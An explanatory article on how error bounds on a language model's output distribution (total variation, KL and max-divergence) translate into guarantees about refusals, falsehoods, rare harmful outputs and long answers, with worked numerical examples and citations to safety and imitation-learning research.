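# What error bounds on a language model's output distribution do and do not guarantee about its behaviour

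## What does it mean for a language model to match a target distribution?

An error bound on a language model's output distribution is a theorem that limits how far the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs can be from those of a target it should match. Researchers have used such bounds to argue that a well-chosen prompt can substitute for further training, that a model can learn a task from a few examples, and that a model trained on copyrighted text will rarely reproduce it. People who read these theorems usually want to know something more concrete, such as whether the model will refuse a dangerous request or state a falsehood. Using a bound to answer such questions takes some care, starting with understanding what the probabilities are.

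### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model's output is this whole list of probabilities, and that picking a token from it is a separate step. To write an answer, software draws a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special end token.

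The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before position $t$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives the first token probability 0.9, the second token 0.8 given the first, and the end marker 0.5 given both, the two-token answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The full distribution is too large to write out as a list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count. The model has to supply only 50,000 numbers at each position.

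Every factor in the formula depends on the prompt, so the model has one distribution over answers for each prompt, called the conditioned distribution. Changing the prompt changes this distribution without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt that contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. So "the model's distribution" means its distribution given some prompt, and a comparison with a target has to begin with one prompt at a time.

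### What the target can be

Some theorems take another model's distribution as the target. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A fine-tuned model is a base model whose weights have been trained further on examples of a task. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, asks whether a base model given the fine-tuning examples in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model's distribution. This target is concrete because anyone with access to the fine-tuned model can compute the probability it assigns to any answer.

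The Bayes-optimal predictor is a more abstract target. In the set-up of Xie and colleagues, each training document comes from a hidden "concept", roughly a topic or task, and a prompt gives evidence about which concept is at work. The predictor weighs every concept by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

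Suppose the examples make it 90% likely that the task is naming nationalities and 10% likely that it is naming occupations. If "Polish" has probability 0.8 under the first reading and 0 under the second, the predictor gives it probability 0.72. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, so the model is identical to this predictor. Later work drops that assumption. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) bounds the gap between the predictor and a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) computes the predictor for artificial data sources and compares trained transformers with it.

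Another possible target is the distribution of the training data, but that phrase is ambiguous. Aboulalaâ complains that writers use the same letter for the distribution that generates text in a language, the finite corpus sampled from it, and the fitted model. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would be useless, because it would give zero probability to every passage the corpus does not contain. The goal is to be close to the underlying distribution, but training only measures closeness to the corpus. A high probability under either means that a text is typical, not that it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when the training distribution contains no false statements, base models fitted to it should still make certain kinds of error.

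Finally, the target can be a trusted person or policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what has happened so far. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) have in mind something like randomly sampled humans, who need to be trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. No one can write down the probabilities of such a target. We can only observe what the people do and train a model to imitate them, so in practice we may be controlling the distance to the imitation rather than to the people.

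Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a related target, a "safe" model trained without access to a given copyrighted work. If the prompt contains the work and an instruction to print it, the safe model will print it, and so will any model that matches the safe one. Vyas et al. regard this as reasonable, by analogy with pasting text into a word processor. The example shows that a model that matches a target also reproduces the target's faults.

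### The distances, on one small example

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Target $P$ | Model $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| I don't know | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of outputs. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, give two other formulas for the same quantity, one from the differences on single answers and one from the overlap:

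$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)| = 1 - \sum_y \min\big(P(y), Q(y)\big).$$

In the example, the gap is largest for the set containing only "Sydney", at 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives the same value, (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15, as does one minus the overlap, 1 − (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.15. TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no output in common.

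KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is an average log ratio of the two probabilities. Since one has to choose which distribution to average over, there are two versions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Forward KL is an average over the target's outputs, and reverse KL is an average over the model's. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses the same names for a student model that learns to imitate a teacher, where forward KL is KL(teacher‖student) and reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher). With natural logarithms, forward KL in the example is 0.108 + 0.056 − 0.069 = 0.094, and reverse KL is −0.092 − 0.045 + 0.277 = 0.140. Reverse KL is larger because the model gives "Sydney" four times the target's probability, and reverse KL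 weights that answer by the model's probability of 0.2, while forward KL weights it by the target's 0.05.

The difference becomes extreme when a probability is zero, because KL is infinite if the distribution it averages over gives some output a positive probability and the other distribution gives it none. If the target changes so that "Sydney" has probability 0 and "Canberra" 0.75, and the model stays the same, reverse KL becomes infinite, while forward KL is 0.223 and TV is 0.20.

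Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model gives to text drawn from the target, and it is the loss that training pushes down. It equals forward KL plus the target's own entropy, a measure of how spread out the target is:

$$-\sum_y P(y) \log Q(y) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y).$$

For the original target, the loss of 0.840 is the sum of a KL divergence of 0.094 and an entropy of 0.746. Even a perfect copy of the target would have a loss of 0.746. Measuring how far a model is from its target therefore requires the entropy as well as the loss, and the entropy of real text is hard to obtain. Differences in loss between two models on the same data are more informative, because the entropy cancels.

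Max-divergence replaces the average with the worst case. It is the largest log ratio by which one distribution exceeds the other on any single output:

$$D_{\max}(Q \,\|\, P) = \max_{y:\,Q(y)>0} \log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The worst answer here is again "Sydney", with a ratio of 0.20/0.05 = 4, so the max-divergence of the model from the target is log 4 = 1.386, or 2 bits in the base-2 logarithms that Vyas and colleagues use. In the other direction, the largest ratio of target to model is only 1.25, on "I don't know", which gives a max-divergence of 0.223. Vyas and colleagues call this measure maximum KL divergence, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) uses a shortened form of that name, and statisticians call it the Rényi divergence of order infinity. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that Rényi divergence never falls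 as the order rises, so KL (0.140 here) never exceeds max-divergence (1.386) in the same direction.

### What counts as behaviour

None of these distances is defined in terms of refusals or falsehoods. "Behaviour" is a loose word, so it helps to tie it to quantities one can compute from a distribution.

The simplest measure is the probability that an output falls in a given set. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it gives to the errors. In the example, the only false statement is "Sydney", and the error rate is 0.05 for the target and 0.20 for the model. The set could also be refusals, or answers that contain instructions for a weapon. The distribution doesn't determine which outputs belong to the set, so someone has to decide. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model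 Behaviors*, test models for dangerous chemical instructions, and one of their stand-ins for "useful instructions" is whether a telltale keyword appears in the output.

People often care how good an answer is on some scale. The relevant quantity is then the expected score, $\sum_y Q(y)\, r(x,y)$, where $r$ might be a test mark or a rating from human judges. If "Canberra" scores 1, "I don't know" 0 and "Sydney" −1, the target's expected score is 0.65 and the model's is 0.40. The probability that an answer belongs to a given set is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

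Neither figure covers what happens when people use a model again and again. If the $i$-th of $n$ queries leads to the behaviour with probability $p_i$, and the outputs are independent draws, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If a user asks about Australia's capital ten times, the chance of at least one "Sydney" is 40% under the target and 89% under the model. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk, and they study it because evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

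All of this assumes that the software samples from the model's unaltered distribution, which it often does not. A temperature setting $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the three answers are single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the model's probability of "Sydney" from 0.20 to 0.09. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the model and the target would both answer "Canberra" every time. A bound on the original distribution may not hold for the altered one. Altering the distribution can also make tests misleading. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that evaluations based on greedy answers falsely indicated that a model had unlearned material or become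 aligned.

### Five questions to ask of a theorem

A recent result has most of the parts that a reader will meet elsewhere. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, consider two models with response distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$, each trained towards a target of its own, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(q_1(\cdot \mid x), q_2(\cdot \mid x)\big) \;\le\; \eta + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_1 \varepsilon_1}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_2 \varepsilon_2}{2}}.$$

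Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the prompts that people send. Each $\varepsilon$ is a model's excess loss, meaning its average forward KL from its own target on training prompts. Each $\kappa$ caps how much more common a prompt can be in use than it was in training, and $\eta$ is the average TV between the two targets. Five questions help to interpret a bound like the one on the right-hand side.

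1. **Which distance does the theorem bound, and in which direction?** KL and max-divergence change when the two distributions swap places. Notation varies too: in a theorem on next tokens, Sharma bounds the plain sum of absolute differences, which is twice TV and would be 0.30 in the Australian example.

2. **Does the bound hold for every prompt, or on average over prompts?** Qiao and colleagues bound an average. Sharma's main theorem covers all prompts, and Vyas and colleagues define one limit for a single prompt and another for all of them.

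3. **Is the bound token-level or sequence-level?** An error of 0.01 could refer to the next token alone or to a complete answer of a thousand tokens.

4. **What does the theorem assume?** A common assumption is realisability, also called well-specification: the target is among the distributions that the model, or its prior over tasks, can represent. Xie and colleagues assume it for the task in the prompt, whereas Aboulalaâ notes that the true law of a language generally lies outside the family a model can express. Other assumptions concern the prompts, like the finite $\kappa$ above, which rules out prompts of a kind that training never covered.

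5. **Does the bound contain an error term that nothing limits?** Sharma's bounds for text generation have the form $\varepsilon + \eta$, where more examples shrink $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ is whatever error in-context learning itself introduces, which the proof assumes to be small. The $\eta$ of Qiao and colleagues is a different quantity, the gap between two targets, and they did not observe it for any of the 32 models they compared.

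## What does a small distance guarantee about a model's outputs?

Suppose that for some prompt the total variation distance between a model $Q$ and its target $P$ is at most ε. By definition, the model's probability of producing an output in any given set is then within ε of the target's, whether or not anyone thought of that set in advance. The set could be refusals, false statements, or outputs that contain someone's telephone number. For example, if the target refuses 30% of the time and ε is 0.01, the model refuses between 29% and 31% of the time.

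### Scores and tests

The same ε limits the gap in average quality. Let $s(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[s] - \mathbb{E}_Q[s] = \sum_y \big(P(y)-Q(y)\big)\,s(y) \;\le \sum_{y:\,P(y)>Q(y)} \big(P(y)-Q(y)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

because the sum is largest when $s$ is 1 wherever $P$ exceeds $Q$ and 0 everywhere else. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction. For a score on a scale of width $L$, the limit is $L\varepsilon$. The scores for Australia's capital ran from −1 to 1 and the TV was 0.15, so the two expected scores could differ by at most 0.30. They actually differed by 0.25.

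A wider range of possible scores weakens the guarantee. In *Diffusion Meta-Prompting and Steering for Generalizable Foundation Model Adaptation*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2026) train a prompt generator for image models on a store of existing prompts. They bound the gap in expected task loss between new and stored prompts, and the main terms of the bound are multiples of the largest possible loss. If an agent can lose up to a million dollars on a task, a TV of 0.01 allows a difference of $10,000 in expected loss. If its losses have no cap, a small TV doesn't limit the difference. Two models with similar scores may also be similarly wrong, as Qiao and colleagues point out.

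TV also limits how well anyone can tell the model from its target. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between the model and the target, draws one output from whichever was chosen, and asks you which it came from. A test is a rule for answering "model" if the output is in some set $A$ and "target" otherwise. Under this rule, you answer "model" with probability $Q(A)$ when the output came from the model and $P(A)$ when it came from the target. The difference $Q(A) - P(A)$ is the test's advantage, and it cannot exceed TV. Your chance of guessing right is one half plus half the advantage. In the Australian example, the best rule is to answer "model" on seeing "Sydney", which is right 57.5% of the time. If TV is 0.01, no human or machine judge can be right more than 50.5% of the time.

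That holds for a single output, but many outputs together can reveal a difference that one cannot. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) works through the problem of telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. The TV between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01. By Canonne's argument, a test needs at least about 5,100 tosses to tell them apart correctly 90% of the time, and counting heads over 16,500 tosses is enough.

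### What happens to the output afterwards

People and programs usually process a model's output, for example by filtering it, translating it, running it as code or acting on its advice. This can't increase the TV between the model and the target, as long as the same processing applies to both. To see why, let $K(y)$ be the probability that the processing turns output $y$ into something in a set $B$. Since $K$ is a score between 0 and 1, its expected values under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most ε, whatever $B$ is. This is the data-processing inequality, and KL divergence obeys it too, in both directions. The probability that the text persuades its reader, or that code in it crashes a server, therefore also differs by at most ε between the model and the target.

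Processing the outputs can greatly reduce the distance. If the target always writes "Canberra" and the model always writes "It's Canberra", their TV is 1, the maximum, but it drops to 0 once a program extracts the name of the city. To account for this, Qiao and colleagues convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They prove that if the two models' answers are paired to minimise the average distance between their embeddings, that average is at most TV times the largest distance between any two embeddings. So a small TV implies similar meanings, though meanings can also be similar when TV is large.

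The inequality doesn't cover greedy decoding, because greedy decoding uses the probabilities directly instead of sampling from them. Suppose the target gives "Canberra" 0.505 and "Sydney" 0.495, and the model reverses these probabilities. The TV is only 0.01, but under greedy decoding the target always answers "Canberra" and the model always answers "Sydney". Qiao and colleagues note that a guarantee for greedy answers needs an extra assumption, such as a clear margin between the leading probabilities. For one-token answers, a margin of more than 2ε in the target's distribution is enough.

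### From KL divergence to total variation

Theorems about training usually limit KL divergence, because the training loss is forward KL plus a constant. Pinsker's inequality converts such a limit into one on TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The proof that Canonne gives is short. Take any set $A$, with $p = P(A)$ and $q = Q(A)$. Sorting outputs into "in $A$" and "not in $A$" is a kind of processing, so it cannot raise the KL divergence. For the two sorted outcomes, the divergence equals

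$$\int_q^p \frac{p-x}{x(1-x)}\,dx \;\ge\; 4\int_q^p (p-x)\,dx = 2(p-q)^2,$$

since $x(1-x)$ is never more than 1/4. Choosing the set with the largest gap gives the inequality. Because TV is the same in both directions, Pinsker's inequality also holds with reverse KL, and a reader who knows both can use the smaller. In the Australian example, forward KL of 0.094 gives a limit of 0.22 on a TV that is really 0.15.

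At a KL of 2 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) the right-hand side reaches 1, and beyond that the bound is vacuous. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality avoids this problem:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}}.$$

It follows from the overlap formula for TV. The smaller of the two probabilities, summed over all outputs, gives $1-\mathrm{TV}$, and the larger gives $1+\mathrm{TV}$, so

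$$1-\mathrm{TV}^2 = \sum_y \min(P,Q)\,\sum_y \max(P,Q) \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_y \sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}\Big)^2 \ge\; e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs.

| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker: TV at most | Bretagnolle–Huber: TV at most |
|---|---|---|
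| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.00 (vacuous) | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.58 (vacuous) | 0.997 |

Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a KL of about 1.6 nats, though never by more than a factor of √2, as Canonne shows. Above that, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter. Long answers often fall in this range because KL accumulates token by token, but the guarantee there is still weak. At 5 nats, it ensures only that the model has at least a 0.3% chance of doing something the target is certain to do.

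As the top row shows, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.01 only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0002 nats.

### Rare outputs

A TV of 0.01 is informative about refusals when the target refuses 30% of the time, but much less informative about things the target rarely does. Suppose the target gives out harmful instructions once in a million outputs. The limit allows the model to do so with probability up to 0.010001, or about once in a hundred outputs, which is ten thousand times as often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the one-in-a-million rate to illustrate the scale of deployment. At a million queries a day, that rate produces one harmful output a day on average, while a rate of one in a hundred would produce 10,000.

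Small probabilities of this kind are common in models that have had safety training. Angell and colleagues asked five such models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around the training), and had another model judge the answers. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. The figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27.1%. Many of the probabilities that matter for safety are therefore much smaller than an additive error of 0.01.

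A model close to the target can also omit something the target occasionally outputs. If the target mentions a dangerous drug interaction in one answer out of 500, a model within 0.01 of the target may never mention it.

The two KL divergences treat the harmful case very differently. Let the model's harm rate be exactly 0.01, and let the model otherwise match the target, so that harmful outputs have the same relative probabilities under both, and so do harmless ones. Then

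$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 10^{-6}\log\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01} + 0.999999\,\log\frac{0.999999}{0.99} \approx -0.00001 + 0.01005 \approx 0.010,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.0921 - 0.0099 \approx 0.082.$$

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, which are almost never harmful, so its harmful term is negligible and slightly negative. Nearly all of the 0.010 comes from the 1% of probability that the model has moved away from harmless outputs. It would be the same if the model had moved that 1% to some other output the target hardly ever produces, such as a harmless but odd turn of phrase. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, one in a hundred of which is harmful, and each harmful output contributes the log of 10,000, the ratio of the model's harm rate to the target's. If the target's harm rate were one in a billion,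 forward KL would still be 0.010, but reverse KL would rise to 0.151. Ordinary training lowers forward KL, so a model with an excellent loss can still have a harm rate far above its target's.

One can also work backwards from a given KL divergence to the highest harm rate it allows. Suppose the divergence is at most 0.01 nats and the target's harm rate is one in a million. Pinsker's inequality allows a harm rate of about 7%. Solving the two-outcome formulas above directly gives 1.0% if the limit is on forward KL and 0.16%, or one in 640, if it is on reverse KL. Pinsker's inequality is so loose here because its proof replaces $x(1-x)$ with 1/4, which is accurate when $x$ is near one half and very inaccurate when it is near zero. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point about estimating error rates from samples: when the observed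 rate is close to zero, the KL form of the inequality is significantly tighter than the form relaxed with Pinsker's inequality.

The choice of method matters even more for stricter goals. A reverse KL below $4 \times 10^{-7}$ nats is enough to guarantee that the model does harm at most twice in a million outputs, but getting the same guarantee through Pinsker's inequality requires $2 \times 10^{-12}$ nats. A bound on max-divergence directly limits the ratio of the two probabilities, so it suits rare events better, but it is harder to achieve.

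### Averages over prompts

The bounds so far apply to a single prompt, but many theorems bound an average over prompts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) bounds the TV between a model's next-token distribution and the true one, averaged over the contexts that occur in the language. It shows that the number of training tokens needed to bring this average below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², if the model fits its training data perfectly and no token's true probability falls below a fixed minimum. By the paper's count, GPT-3 learned from about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, while the full table of its next-token probabilities has around $10^{9632}$ entries. The average can be small even with so few tokens because it gives almost no weight to contexts that almost never occur.

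A mean TV of 0.01 is compatible with perfect agreement on 99% of prompts and total disagreement on the remaining 1%. Since TV is never negative, at most 2% of prompts can have a TV of 0.5 or more, and at most 10% can have a TV of 0.1 or more. We cannot tell from the average which prompts those are.

A limit on mean KL allows less of the error to be concentrated on a few prompts. If the mean forward KL is 0.0002 nats, the mean TV is again at most 0.01. But by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a TV of 0.99 on some prompt requires a KL of at least 3.9 nats there, so no more than about one prompt in 20,000 can have a TV that large.

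One in 20,000 may still be too many, because harm is spread unevenly across prompts. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query leads to a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and they find that much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries where this is highest. Larger deployments should include more extreme queries. The highest elicitation probability among 100 queries should be at about the 99th percentile, and among 10,000 queries at about the 99.99th. These queries don't have to look unusual. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An average over prompts can therefore hide large differences between prompts that a person would regard as the same question.

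### When the mix of prompts changes

An average also depends on which prompts people send, and these are rarely the ones the model trained on. The theorem by Qiao and colleagues that served as an example earlier shows what happens to a bound in that case. The proof begins with one prompt, the two models $q_1$ and $q_2$, and their targets $p_1$ and $p_2$. The TV between two distributions is never more than the sum of the TVs along any route between them, so one can go from the first model to its target, across to the other target, and from there to the second model:

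$$\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2) \le \mathrm{TV}(q_1,p_1) + \mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2) + \mathrm{TV}(p_2,q_2).$$

Averaged over the prompts in use, the middle term is η, the difference between the targets. Pinsker's inequality bounds each outer term by the square root of half a KL divergence. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so it is enough to bound each model's mean KL on the prompts in use. Training limits the mean KL only on training prompts, where it is ε. If no prompt is more than κ times as common in use as in training, the mean KL in use is at most κε. Each outer term then averages at most $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon/2}$, and the average difference between the models is at most $\eta + 2\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon/2}$.

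Suppose the two models have the same target, so that η is 0, and each has a mean KL of 0.0002 nats from it in training. If people send the same mix of prompts as in training, κ is 1 and the models differ by at most 0.02 on average. At κ = 100 the limit is 0.2, and at κ = 2,500 it is 1, which rules out nothing. A κ of 2,500 is plausible, since it would arise if jailbreaks made up one in 2,500 training prompts and an attacker sent nothing else. For kinds of prompts that training never covered, there is no guarantee. A company that tests its model on ordinary traffic and then opens it to the public may be in roughly this position.

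Qiao and colleagues divide ε into what the model cannot represent, what the training procedure failed to find, and the error from having a finite sample. More training data shrinks only the last of these. Better training does not shrink η. For example, if one developer's training examples show refusals to medical questions and another's show answers, two models that learn their examples perfectly will disagree on every medical question.

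The target can also be unclear. The theorem fits a base model well, since its training directly lowers its KL divergence from a distribution of text. Developers then train most chatbots further on instructions, human preferences and safety rules, and may add filters around the finished system. The bound needs a value of ε for that finished system. Qiao and colleagues say that applying the theorem to it requires a separate argument that its outputs are close, in log loss, to some suitable target.

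## How do small prediction errors add up over a long answer?

Training measures a model's error on each token, but people read and act on whole answers. A 2,000-token answer gives the model 2,000 chances to depart from its target, so anyone using a token-level bound to judge a whole answer needs to know how the errors combine.

### From tokens to sequences

KL divergences simply add. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the log ratio for the whole answer is a sum of log ratios for the tokens. Averaging that sum over answers drawn from the target gives the chain rule:

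$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The forward KL divergence between the target's and the model's distributions over whole answers is the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, each averaged over prefixes sampled from the target. Reverse KL follows the same rule, but with prefixes sampled from the model.

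For total variation distance, Ji and colleagues prove an inequality of the same shape:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If the target writes the first $t$ tokens of an answer and the model writes the rest, then $t = 0$ gives the model's distribution over answers and $t = T$ gives the target's. Raising $t$ by one changes the source of a single token. The model writes the later tokens in the same way in both cases, which can't increase the TV, so the distribution over answers changes by at most the average next-token TV at that position. By the triangle inequality, the TV between the model's and the target's distributions over answers is at most the sum of these $T$ changes.

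Suppose a model has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token. Over 2,000 tokens this adds up to 2 nats, at which Pinsker's inequality gives only the trivial bound of 1 on total variation distance (TV), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives about 0.93. Converting each token's KL to TV before adding gives a looser bound, because Pinsker's inequality allows 0.022 per token and the sum passes 1 after 45 tokens. Even when the KL is added first, using Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.01 over 2,000 tokens requires a divergence of at most one ten-millionth of a nat per token.

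This growth is not always an artefact of the method. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that even for a simple class of models, the sequence-level KL left after training can grow in proportion to length. Coverage need not get worse, where coverage measures how rarely the model gives an output drawn from the target distribution less than 1/N of the probability the target gives it.

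### What a vacuous bound leaves open

If a theorem allows a TV of 0.93, the true TV may still be far lower. A high TV may also come from differences in wording alone, as it did with "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

A long answer might have a hundred places where either "do not" or "don't" would fit. Suppose the target uses "don't" half the time, the model uses it 60% of the time, and they agree on everything else. Each choice adds 0.020 nats of KL divergence, for a total of about 2 nats. The total variation distance is about 0.68, so someone who counted the contractions could tell the two apart fairly well. But the model would refuse, state falsehoods and give dangerous instructions exactly as often as the target.

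In another example, a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. The target always begins with "No" and then explains for 2,000 tokens. The model begins with "No" 13.5% of the time and with "Yes" otherwise, and after "No" it matches the target perfectly. The KL divergence is log(1/0.135), which is again 2 nats, or an average of 0.001 nats per token, but this model gives dangerous advice 86.5% of the time.

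### When a model continues its own text

A base model is trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it has partly written itself, including its mistakes. By the chain rule, forward KL averages the model's next-token errors over beginnings drawn from the target, so it places no limit on what the model does after a beginning that has zero probability under the target. The online essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a chess example in which ChatGPT may wrongly write that the queen was captured and then continue as if it had been, which takes the text even further from anything in a chess book.

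Researchers met this problem earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, for example in driving. Text generation is a special case in which each token is an action and the text so far is the situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound, so that the bound on the learner's extra loss grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the theorem for a task of $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and in some problems the excess does grow that fast.

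*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short calculation. Suppose the learner never gets back on track after a mistake. It makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and then loses all of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{T,\; T^2\varepsilon\}.$$

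With ε = 0.001, the learner loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100. On a task twice as long, it loses 18.8 out of 200, nearly four times as many. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

So the quadratic growth depends on mistakes being hard to undo. Ross and colleagues prove that if a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. But in this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the learner's own actions lead to, and training on the expert's records doesn't measure that rate. Their algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations that come up, and training the learner on the answers.

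### A bound that does not grow with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the compounding disappears when the learner minimises log loss, as language models do in training. Where Ross and Bagnell take the error per step as given, they ask how small the error becomes after $n$ demonstrations. Minimising the summed log loss of the tokens amounts to choosing the policy that gives the complete demonstrations the highest probability. If the expert's policy is one of a finite set Π of candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

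$$\sum_y \Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $y$ runs over complete demonstrations. The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, and TV is never more than its square root. The length $T$ doesn't appear anywhere.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $R$ is the highest possible total score. Errors don't compound in this bound because the learner and the expert are in identical situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along either one's path, and training measured it along the expert's path.

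The result requires that the expert be in Π (realisability) and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because otherwise log|Π| generally grows with length. The total score must also have a cap that doesn't depend on length, as it does when the whole answer gets a single mark. If every step is worth a point, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to length, and for an expert who acts partly at random, as writers do, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

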